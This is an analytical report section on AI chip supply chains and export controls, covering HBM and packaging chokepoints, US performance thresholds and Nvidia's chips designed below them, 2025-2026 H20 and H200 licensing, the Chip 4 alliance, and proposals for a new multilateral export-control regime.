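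TSMC began production in Arizona in late 2024 and has since raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. In its 2026 trade agreement with the United States, Taiwan also promised further investment. TSMC expects the finished Arizona site to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips.

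That would leave about 70 percent elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan. Making chips in Arizona also does not make the United States independent until it can package them there. TSMC produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but the processors still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. SK hynix is also expanding into the United States, with a $3.9 billion HBM plant in Indiana. As more of these steps move to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea will have less power to hold American companies to common rules.

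### Memory, fabrication and packaging on the five-part test

| Question | HBM | Leading-edge fabrication | Advanced packaging | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many suppliers? | Three outside China | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | TSMC, with several smaller rivals | ASML alone |
| How long to replace them? | A few years | Many years at competitive cost | Perhaps a few years | Perhaps a decade or more |
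| Can one government stop sales? | The United States can; South Korea can stop most | Taiwan and the United States can both stop TSMC | Taiwan and the United States can both stop TSMC | The Netherlands and the United States can |
| How soon does the buyer lose compute? | Within months, once stocks run out | Within months | Within months | After a year or more |
| What does refusal cost the supplier's country? | Risk to factories and sales in China | Risk of Chinese military or economic pressure | The same as for fabrication | Few lost EUV sales, but possible retaliation |

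Packaging is the weakest of these chokepoints against China. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the circuits in a processor, so factories can make it without EUV machines, and Chinese companies already package Huawei's AI chips. Packaging limits world output mainly because demand for TSMC's packaging exceeds the capacity it has built, and competitors can add capacity given time and orders.

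HBM and processors are harder to replace, and because Nvidia cannot finish an AI chip without them, withholding them takes effect much sooner than withholding EUV machines. A suppliers group could hold back HBM for a month after a violation and resume deliveries when the buyer complied. This would be more proportionate than refusing a machine that a factory will use for decades. But a buyer with a large stockpile, like the one Huawei had, could wait out a short suspension.

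Refusing to sell HBM to China would now have little direct cost, because the American control already blocks most legal sales and other customers want all the HBM available. Even before any resale, Bernstein's estimate of what SK hynix has at stake in HBM is only about a tenth of the company's third-quarter revenue. South Korea has more to fear from Chinese action against its companies' factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian and against their sales of ordinary memory. ASML has no comparable factories in China.

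South Korea and Taiwan could also put pressure on the United States, which would be the hardest member to discipline under O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*. If South Korea stopped all exports of HBM, American chip designers would lose suppliers that earn about four-fifths of the world's HBM revenue, and Micron could not fill the gap for years. Taiwan would do even more damage by refusing to supply processors. But the United States could respond by withholding equipment from South Korean companies' factories in both South Korea and China, and both governments rely on the United States for their defence. They would be very unlikely to take that risk over a breach of AI safety rules.

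## Performance thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

A group that controls AI chips has to specify which processors count, because manufacturers also sell fast chips for games, film-making and engineering. The United States has changed its performance threshold several times since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just below it.

### The limits of October 2022

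In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for chips bound for China that reached two limits at once. One applied to the interconnect, the link through which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, and stood at 600 gigabytes a second. The other applied to processing performance and stood at 4,800. To calculate performance, officials multiply the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

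312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was 4 percent above the performance limit, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, was far above both limits. It performs about 989 trillion operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by choosing a different number format. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so both formats give the same score. Officials also ignore the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

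A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by keeping its chips below one of them, and it chose to slow the interconnect. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. Both performed AI calculations as fast as the originals.

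A slower interconnect hurts training most, since the chips must keep combining their results. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds of calculation, after which every chip exchanges 9 gigabytes with the others. The exchange takes 10 milliseconds on an H100 and 22.5 on an H800, so each step takes 11 percent longer on the H800. Engineers can often avoid this delay by having the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next.

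The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained DeepSeek-V3. According to its technical report of December 2024, the training took 2,048 H800s and 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for communication and limited how many servers could share the work on each word fragment. The American limit did not affect the network between servers, which was much slower than even the reduced links inside them.

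DeepSeek therefore had to do some engineering work and give up a modest share of its chips' capacity to work around the interconnect limit. The same number of H100s would probably have finished the job only a little sooner. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A shortage of good chips seems to have held it back more than the slower links did.

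### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit. It kept the performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The new rule ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800, and also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,285. About ten weeks later Nvidia announced a card for Chinese customers, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

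If BIS had limited only TPP, a company could have replaced one H100 with four small chips that each had a TPP of 4,000 and needed no licence. BIS therefore also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. If each of the four chips measured 200 square millimetres, its density would be 20, far above what BIS allowed.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for a data-centre chip bound for China |
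|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which could still demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which could still demand a licence |

A manufacturer could still freely sell a chip with a TPP of 4,000 if its density was below 1.6, but the chip would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of an H100, and would cost more to make and run.

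Nvidia's answer was the H20. It used the same processor as the H100, about 814 square millimetres in area, with much of the arithmetic disabled. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP was just below 2,400 and its performance density just below 3.2, so Nvidia did not even have to notify BIS. The thresholds no longer covered interconnect speed, so Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes a second. They had never covered memory, and the H20 had more memory than the H100 and higher memory bandwidth.

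| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | 80 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 80 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 80 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | 80 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 96 | No licence until April 2025 |
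| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | 141 | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### Why the H20 ran models well

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in the first stage of training. Running a model depends much more on memory, where the H20 has the advantage.

Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, at one byte per weight, and the record of each user's text takes up another gigabyte. An H100 has room for 10 users. It reads its full 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds to produce one word fragment for each user, or about 420 fragments a second in total. An H20 has room for 26 users and also needs 24 milliseconds to read its memory, so it produces about 1,080 fragments a second, using about half of its arithmetic speed.

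The example favours the H20 because the model's weights nearly fill a single H100. In an eight-chip server, the same model would leave room for hundreds of users, and the H20's weak arithmetic would limit its output. The H100 server would then produce about 40 percent more, which is a small difference given that the H100 needed a licence and the H20 has less than a sixth of its TPP. The H20's memory also made it well suited to reinforcement learning.

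### The H20 licence rule and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The order covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which were not part of the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the order took effect. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

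In July, during trade talks with China, the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained features for tracking the chip or shutting it down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October. The same suspicion could hinder Belfield's plan to build location checks and renewable permissions into chips, since a government may refuse to import a chip that foreigners can switch off.

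### Terms for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff, ABC News reports. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to this import. This lets the government collect the money without directly taxing an export.

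The January 2026 rule made a chip eligible for case-by-case review if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions easily. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. Officials seem to have chosen these thresholds to fit chips already on the market, unlike the earlier thresholds, which Nvidia designed the H20 to fit.

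For each product, the rule also capped the combined TPP of chips shipped to China at half that of chips shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had taken a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could take up to 500,000. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and exporters had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones and that the buyers had safeguards against military use and unauthorised remote access.

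### Chinese purchases in 2026

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few of the chips reached them at first. Nvidia's licensed shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the chips it had American licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its financial year.

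Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 80,000 chips, which together would have roughly as much computing power as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. This estimate is consistent with a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

Many more chips were held up in Hong Kong, about 600,000 H200s according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the same assumed price they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia has reported, so either most of them were still unsold or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, the stock has nearly as much computing power as all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. American export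 law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so it was the Chinese government that kept these chips from mainland companies.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped sending licensed H200s and similar chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast. Kress made the announcement during the 11 days between the news of Jensen Huang's resignation and his return as chief executive.

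In early December 2026, American rules still permitted licensed sales of the H200, Beijing was holding back large imports, and Nvidia had announced no new shipments. Congress might also block sales. In *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called for export-control legislation in the year-end defence bill.

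### Would sales slow Huawei?

Huang defended permitted sales before both houses of Congress in the first week of December. He told House members that a ban would leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to grow and set technical standards. He compared this to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei became a leading supplier. In the Senate, he argued that older American chips should be free to compete abroad wherever the government allows it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

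Software is important to the argument because developers who use Nvidia's chips generally write for CUDA, its programming platform, and would have to adapt and retest their programs before moving to Huawei's chips. Each company that stays with Nvidia therefore leaves Huawei with fewer outside programmers to improve its software.

Critics answer that the chips would immediately strengthen Chinese AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. Senator Katie Britt called Huang's position "totally unacceptable". Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in the question,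 since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers.

The evidence from 2026 supports the critics' view of the short term. As long as Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can produce, most H200s would add to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Beijing's import limits can also protect Huawei's market, whatever Washington permits.

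Huang has a better case over the longer term. Beijing has held H200s at the border, which suggests that they threaten Chinese chipmakers. A government could also keep buyers dependent for longer by selling them finished chips but not the machines to make them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called controls on those machines crucial to the American lead. A suppliers group would also benefit from this dependence, because a buyer that relies on its members' chips has more to lose by breaking safety rules. But each sale would also add to the buyer's stock of chips, so a later refusal to sell would do less damage.

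### Choosing what to measure

Chipmakers can easily design around a limit on a single measure. Nvidia reduced interconnect speed when BIS measured it, then reduced arithmetic speed when BIS measured that instead, and each time kept or improved the features BIS did not measure. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits, so a manufacturer could comply by reducing whichever feature its customers needed less. A control list should therefore set limits for arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, and apply to any chip that exceeds at least one of them.

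However, such a list would cover more harmless products. The RTX 4090 exceeds the limit for arithmetic, although it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and most of its buyers use it for games. Officials could avoid much of this problem by checking whether the processor comes packaged with high-bandwidth memory. All six chips in the table do, whereas gaming cards use cheaper graphics memory. Designers would respond to this test too. Nvidia has already built the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip for China with graphics memory, and a few companies make AI chips that hold their data on the processor itself. High-bandwidth memory would therefore work better as one criterion among several than as the whole definition.

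The list also depends on which uses of AI the group wants to limit. A government worried about large numbers of AI agents would have missed much of what the H20 could do if it had looked only at TPP.

### How often to revise the list

BIS took a year to close the gap in its rules that allowed exports of the A800 and H800, and about 18 months to close the one that allowed exports of the H20. Nvidia needed only about a month to announce the A800, because disabling part of an existing chip is much faster than designing a new one. A group that revised its list once a year by consensus, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do, would usually lag behind chipmakers.

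Members could instead agree on a faster procedure for new products. A manufacturer would submit each new data-centre chip for review before exporting it, and the members' technical experts could place it under temporary control until the next full revision. The US government can already impose controls quickly by writing to a single company, as it did over the H20. Other members would need similar powers in their own laws, or a manufacturer could ship from whichever member was slowest. Frequent changes are expensive for companies, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows, but an early review would at least warn them before they built up stock.

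Revisions can also make thresholds worse for safety. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence in 2022, and by 2026 officials would consider selling China chips with more than four times that TPP. If a government wants only to keep a rival a generation behind, it can raise its ceiling each time a better chip appears. Huang's proposal to sell older generations would work this way, and the B200 would eventually be an older chip too. A limit on dangerous capabilities would instead have to become stricter as algorithms improve.

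### Single chips or the total

A threshold for individual chips does not limit how much compute a buyer can assemble. A million H20s perform about as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s. The buyer would pay more for servers, networking and electricity, but a government could afford that.

American officials have started to limit totals as well. The January rule ties sales to China to sales in the United States, which preserves a lead but lets the permitted amount grow without end. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have put a fixed cap on imports by many countries. The rule of November 2026 on remote access also uses a fixed figure. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H200s:

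12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, a data centre with 750 such chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. The threshold is nearly 50 times the computing power that Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored cluster. Since it applies to each data centre or linked group, a Chinese company could in principle stay under it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

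Totals are much harder to enforce than limits on single chips. An official can check a chip against a threshold by reading its specifications, but enforcing a total requires knowing where all the chips are and who uses them. Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that end users were difficult to identify because they were often not his customers. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia plans to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 chips already in data centres. That is only a sixth of the reported stock in Hong Kong, and Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

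A suppliers group would probably need both kinds of limit. It could require manufacturers to register every chip above a low performance threshold, and cap how many of those chips each buyer may have.

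## The Chip 4 alliance

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold most of the chokepoints in AI chip production. In 2021 and 2022 American officials tried to bring the four together in a group that newspapers called Chip 4 or Fab 4 (a fab is a chip factory). Its official name was the US-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group.

### Two online meetings

The proposal followed the COVID-19 pandemic's chip shortage, which forced some carmakers to halt production. Accounts differ on when the proposal began. Tech Wire Asia's *Is there really a Chip 4 Alliance?* dates it to March 2022, while Global Taiwan Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities for the “Chip 4” Group* (2022) refers to reports of American talks in 2021.

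Working-level officials from the four governments held a preliminary meeting online on 28 September 2022. The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy in Taipei, hosted it, its spokesperson told Reuters (via FX Empire). The four governments announced no agenda and no date for a second meeting. A few days later, the United States unilaterally imposed its October 2022 export controls on China.

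Senior officials met online for one hour on 16 February 2023. According to an official at Taiwan's economy ministry, quoted by the Taipei Times (2023), the Taiwanese side argued for an early-warning system covering the whole supply chain, including raw materials and equipment. The official said that nobody raised export controls or relations with China. South Korea kept its presence modest. Its chief representative came from its mission in Taipei, and officials from two ministries in Seoul only observed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest*.

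### Did the four form an alliance?

Later writers disagree about what these meetings created. Hu (2024), in *Cross-Strait Tensions*, wrote in September that South Korea had "recently joined" the alliance, but cited no agreement. The Diplomat's *How the ‘Fab 4’ Can Bring Clarity to Semiconductor Supply Chains* says that the four formed a consultative body in September 2022, which held "sporadic meetings" and then went dormant. Clarke and Eads (2023), in *Chip Four Alliance Plus the Netherlands*, still called the alliance a Biden administration proposal.

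The evidence supports something between these accounts. A working group existed and met at least twice, and South Korea "joined" in the sense that it attended. But there is no sign that the members took on obligations or agreed on how to make decisions. Hess and Kleinhans (2023), in *Chip Diplomacy*, reviewed more than 150 government documents on chip partnerships and reported that the four had released no official document on the initiative. They thought a joint statement unlikely, partly because China had objected so early.

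The group may have met again in private. Hess and Kleinhans point out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands also kept their talks on chipmaking equipment confidential. But the equipment talks led to new export rules that companies had to follow, and Chip 4 has produced no comparable rule. In December 2025 the United States launched a wider grouping, Pax Silica, and countries including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands attended its inauguration, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

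### What the group discussed

Clarke and Eads list four subjects on the American agenda: supply-chain security, worker training, research and development, and the harmonisation of subsidies. Governments were offering chipmakers large sums to build factories, and without coordination they could bid against one another for the same factories. An early-warning system would have let officials share information about materials, equipment and production and see shortages coming.

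The alliance's purpose was never settled. In *Clash or Consensus?* (2022), Corrado could not tell whether the group would share information, coordinate investment, find alternative suppliers or align export controls. The Global Taiwan Institute thought the alliance could help coordinate export controls, but expected more from direct cooperation between the United States and Taiwan.

Governments handled export controls outside the Chip 4. In September 2022 the United States and South Korea agreed to set up a bilateral working group on dual-use exports, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with South Korea’s Minister of Trade*. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding on chipmaking equipment in early 2023, shortly before the Chip 4 senior officials met.

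None of the published agendas mentions AI safety. Chip 4 mainly aimed to secure chips for its own members, whereas a suppliers group sets terms for selling to others. An early-warning system could still have been useful to a suppliers group, because officials who know who makes and buys each input can more easily notice a diverted shipment.

### South Korea's reservations

South Korea had the most to lose because its chipmakers sold chips and ran factories in China. Kyung Kye-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, said the government should "seek understanding from China first" and then negotiate with the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners*.

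South Korean officials tried to make participation look harmless. The South China Morning Post reported that they called the group a "consultative body" instead of an alliance and said it should not exclude any country. President Yoon Suk-yeol nevertheless called it "necessary" in an interview cited in Tech Wire Asia's *Chip 4 Alliance* (2023).

Samsung also feared losing trade secrets. It competes with TSMC and Intel to make processors for other companies, and joint research could have exposed its materials or transistor designs to both. SK hynix had similar reasons not to help American, Japanese or Taiwanese memory makers. A suppliers group for AI safety would need less of this cooperation, since governments can agree on conditions of sale without asking their companies to share designs. Tracking chips through production, as Belfield and Scher et al. propose, would bring back part of the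 problem, because each company would have to disclose its output and customers.

Hu argues that rivalry with Taiwan also gave South Korea a reason to take part. If tension with China scared customers away from TSMC, Samsung could hope to win their orders, but only if South Korea looked like a dependable American ally. On this account, South Korea stood to gain from Taiwan's losses, which is a poor basis for trust in a small group.

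### Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan had a diplomatic reason to want the group. Few governments recognise it as a state, and the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an American-led forum of the same period, left it out. The Global Taiwan Institute saw regular Chip 4 meetings as a way to bring Taiwan into technology talks with more than one partner.

Taiwan's status also made the group risky for the other members, because China objects to official contacts with Taiwan. This may explain why the host was an institute that is formally not an embassy, and why South Korea sent its representative in Taipei. Such arrangements work for a one-hour discussion, but a suppliers group would need Taiwan to adopt common licensing rules and share information about refused sales. Taiwan also had a great deal of trade at stake. According to Tech Wire Asia, 42 percent of its exports went to mainland China and Hong Kong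 in 2021, compared with 15 percent to the United States.

Japan's doubts were mostly commercial. Tokyo Electron and Nikon sell large amounts of chipmaking equipment to China, and they could lose those customers if Japan cooperated more closely with the United States. The economic security minister, Sanae Takaichi, warned that security measures should not restrict business or damage innovation. But Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, called closer cooperation on export controls "absolutely imperative", and Japan soon restricted equipment sales despite its doubts. It agreed on these controls outside Chip 4, with the Netherlands and the United States, where its toolmakers' main competitors are based.

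Japan and South Korea also distrusted each other. Japan had tightened licensing for exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea's industry minister hoped that Chip 4 would help resolve the dispute, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea joining ‘Chip 4’ meeting despite Beijing’s opposition*.

### Doubts about American motives

Companies in all three Asian economies compete with American ones, and Tom's Hardware, summarising a Financial Times report, found little enthusiasm for research that would help Intel and Micron. American subsidies increased the suspicion, because a Korean or Taiwanese official could reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted a secure supply chain or wanted the factories for itself. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 offered money to foreign and American companies, but only for factories in the United States, and Corrado notes that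 recipients could not build advanced facilities in China.

The suspicion has outlasted the group. During the dispute over SK hynix's Dalian factory in November 2026, China's state-run Global Times accused Washington of putting its geopolitical aims ahead of South Korean companies' commercial interests. Lee accepts that Beijing wants to separate Seoul from Washington, but finds the complaint partly justified. This is a practical problem for a suppliers group, because the United States would be asking its partners to give up sales for safety while competing with them for investment.

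### Beijing's response

China objected to the group before it had met. In July 2022, South Korean media reported that the United States wanted South Korea to say by the end of August whether it would join. Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the United States of "coercive diplomacy" and of trying to relocate industries by force, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on July 19, 2022* (2022).

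A week later the same spokesman addressed South Korea more directly, saying that its trade with China had reached $362 billion in 2021, close to its trade with the United States, Japan and Europe combined, and urging it to remember its long-term interests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on July 26, 2022* (2022)). The Global Times more bluntly warned of retaliation like that which followed South Korea's deployment of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, according to the South Korean political scientist Wang-hwi Lee in *Don't ignore China's opposition to 'Chip 4'*.

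South Korea's chip exports to China then fell for 15 months in a row, which Hu presents as a result of joining. A worldwide slump in memory prices at the time is a more likely cause. Exports began to recover in November 2023, although South Korea had not withdrawn. Pressure from China probably had more effect on what the group left off its agenda. South Korea attended both meetings, but could tell Beijing that the group had no rules aimed at China.

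### The cartel criticism

Jaemin Lee (2024), a law professor at Seoul National University, warned in the Fortune commentary *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply* that Chip 4 could become "an OPEC-style cartel for the digital age". OPEC coordinates oil production among exporting states. Lee put the four members' combined share of the world chip market at 82 percent. He argued that their governments could end up deciding which companies made which parts, where those companies bought materials and who received the chips. In his view, companies under such direction would behave like state-owned enterprises and innovate less. They would also have to discuss their business plans with competitors, which could lead to antitrust cases in the European Union, China or elsewhere.

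This was a far-fetched description of Chip 4, since the group had not agreed on a single rule. The warning fits some proposals for AI governance better. Under a safety condition like Belfield's, governments decide which states may buy advanced chips but leave prices and output to the companies. The superintelligence treaty would let its council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, much as OPEC limits oil. A cap could make existing suppliers very profitable and give them a reason to defend the cap after the danger had passed.

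Even a group without a cap could use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. It could make this harder by publishing its standards, applying them to its own members and letting refused buyers appeal. Lee's antitrust concern also suggests that governments should decide which customers to refuse, so that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would never need to discuss it among themselves.

### Which chokepoints each group would hold

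Chip 4 had a serious gap despite its large market share. By Lee's figures, its members' companies had 77 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, but none of them made EUV machines. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had about 90 percent of the capacity to produce advanced chipmaking equipment in 2022, according to Corrado, but they had few of the factories that use it.

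The table compares both with a six-state group that adds the Netherlands and Germany to Chip 4. A group holds a chokepoint if companies based in its member states supply most of the good outside China.

| Chokepoint | Main suppliers' home | Chip 4 | Equipment trio | Six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes |
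| Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Germany | No | No | Yes |
| EUV resist | Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immersion lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan | Nikon only | Yes | Yes |
| Etching and deposition tools | United States, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | Yes | Intel only | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Yes | Micron only | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Yes | Smaller suppliers only | Yes |

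Under its own law, the United States can block many sales by Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies, which partly fills the gaps in both smaller groups. But it cannot guarantee that those companies will supply a state that meets a safety standard.

### The smallest sufficient group

The number of states a group needs depends on what it wants to withhold. One state is enough to keep finished Nvidia chips from a buyer, because the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could each interrupt the supply by refusing to provide its part.

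Preventing a state from building its own supply chain takes many more governments, because that state can separately buy any input that remains on sale. The smallest group that could control every finished input through its members' own laws consists of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Without Japan, for example, the state could still buy EUV resist and Nikon's immersion machines. Belfield thinks his agreement needs the same five members.

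Germany becomes the sixth member if the group also wants to control the parts of an EUV machine, because Dutch officials cannot stop Zeiss from selling mirrors, or Trumpf from selling lasers, directly to a Chinese project. A group that expects to last ten years or more would therefore want to include Germany.

Each of the six could interrupt production by withholding its own goods, or weaken a common refusal by continuing to sell.

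| Member | What it could stop alone | What a refused state could gain if this member kept selling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chips, and most other steps through its export law | Finished AI chips, until Taiwan or South Korea cut off the inputs |
| Taiwan | TSMC's processors and packaging | Advanced processors, until TSMC ran short of foreign parts and materials |
| South Korea | Most HBM | Memory for processors made at home |
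| Japan | EUV resist and several essential tools | Better equipment and materials for older processes |
| Netherlands | New EUV machines and ASML's servicing | Immersion machines and maintenance |
| Germany | New EUV machines, if it could halt deliveries to ASML | Optics and lasers for a home-built EUV machine |

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do the most to undermine a joint refusal to supply China with inputs, because Huawei already designs its own processors and mainly lacks good memory and chipmaking machines. The United States could punish these countries' companies by withholding American tools and parts, but the other members could not easily discipline the United States. It has licensed sales of the H200 to China, which shows that the most powerful member may also be the one that wants to keep selling.

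If the group decided by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, every member could also block a new rule or a change to the control list. Expanding from four members to six would therefore close the gap in lithography but also add two vetoes. Taiwan would need an equal say despite having no formal diplomatic relations with any of the other five members.

Even acting together, the six governments could not fully control know-how that has already spread through investment. Clarke and Eads report that before the Chip 4 proposal, Chinese and Russian companies had already built links, including in research, across the chip industries of the four and the Netherlands. When governments force such investors to sell their shares, lawsuits can delay the sale, and the investors keep what they have learned.

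## Proposals for a new export-control regime among chip-equipment states

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding on chipmaking equipment outside Chip 4, and they have never turned it into a standing organisation. Since 2022 several American writers have proposed one. Its purpose would be to keep advanced equipment from China, whatever China did about AI safety. The proposals are still relevant to AI governance, because a safety regime would need many of the same governments to agree on terms of sale.

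### The Wassenaar deadlock

The proposals share the premise that the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot keep up with chip technology. Its members hold only one plenary meeting a year, and because they decide by consensus, adding a technology to the control list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

Russia has vetoed updates to the list since 2022, as Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* explains. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and any such decision would need Russia's own vote. CSIS adds that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members.

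Even without Russia, Wassenaar would be a poor fit. Its founding document covers dangerous build-ups of conventional arms and commits members not to obstruct genuine civilian trade. A lithography machine for a commercial chip factory in Shanghai falls outside that mandate unless someone can connect it to a weapon. Many allied governments had written their export laws around Wassenaar's lists, so their officials often could not restrict an unlisted good unless they could link it to weapons of mass destruction, a military user or an arms embargo.

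Members also decide on their own licences, so one can approve a sale while another is still deciding whether to allow its companies to sell the same equipment. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* gives an example from the 1990s, when China launched Project 909 to develop its own chips. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment while American officials were still discussing whether to license sales by American companies.

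### Adopting the same controls separately

Western governments have partly worked around the veto through an approach specialists call "Wassenaar minus one". When Russia blocks a new control, like-minded members adopt much the same control in their national laws. France did this for quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, and Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and others made similar changes that year.

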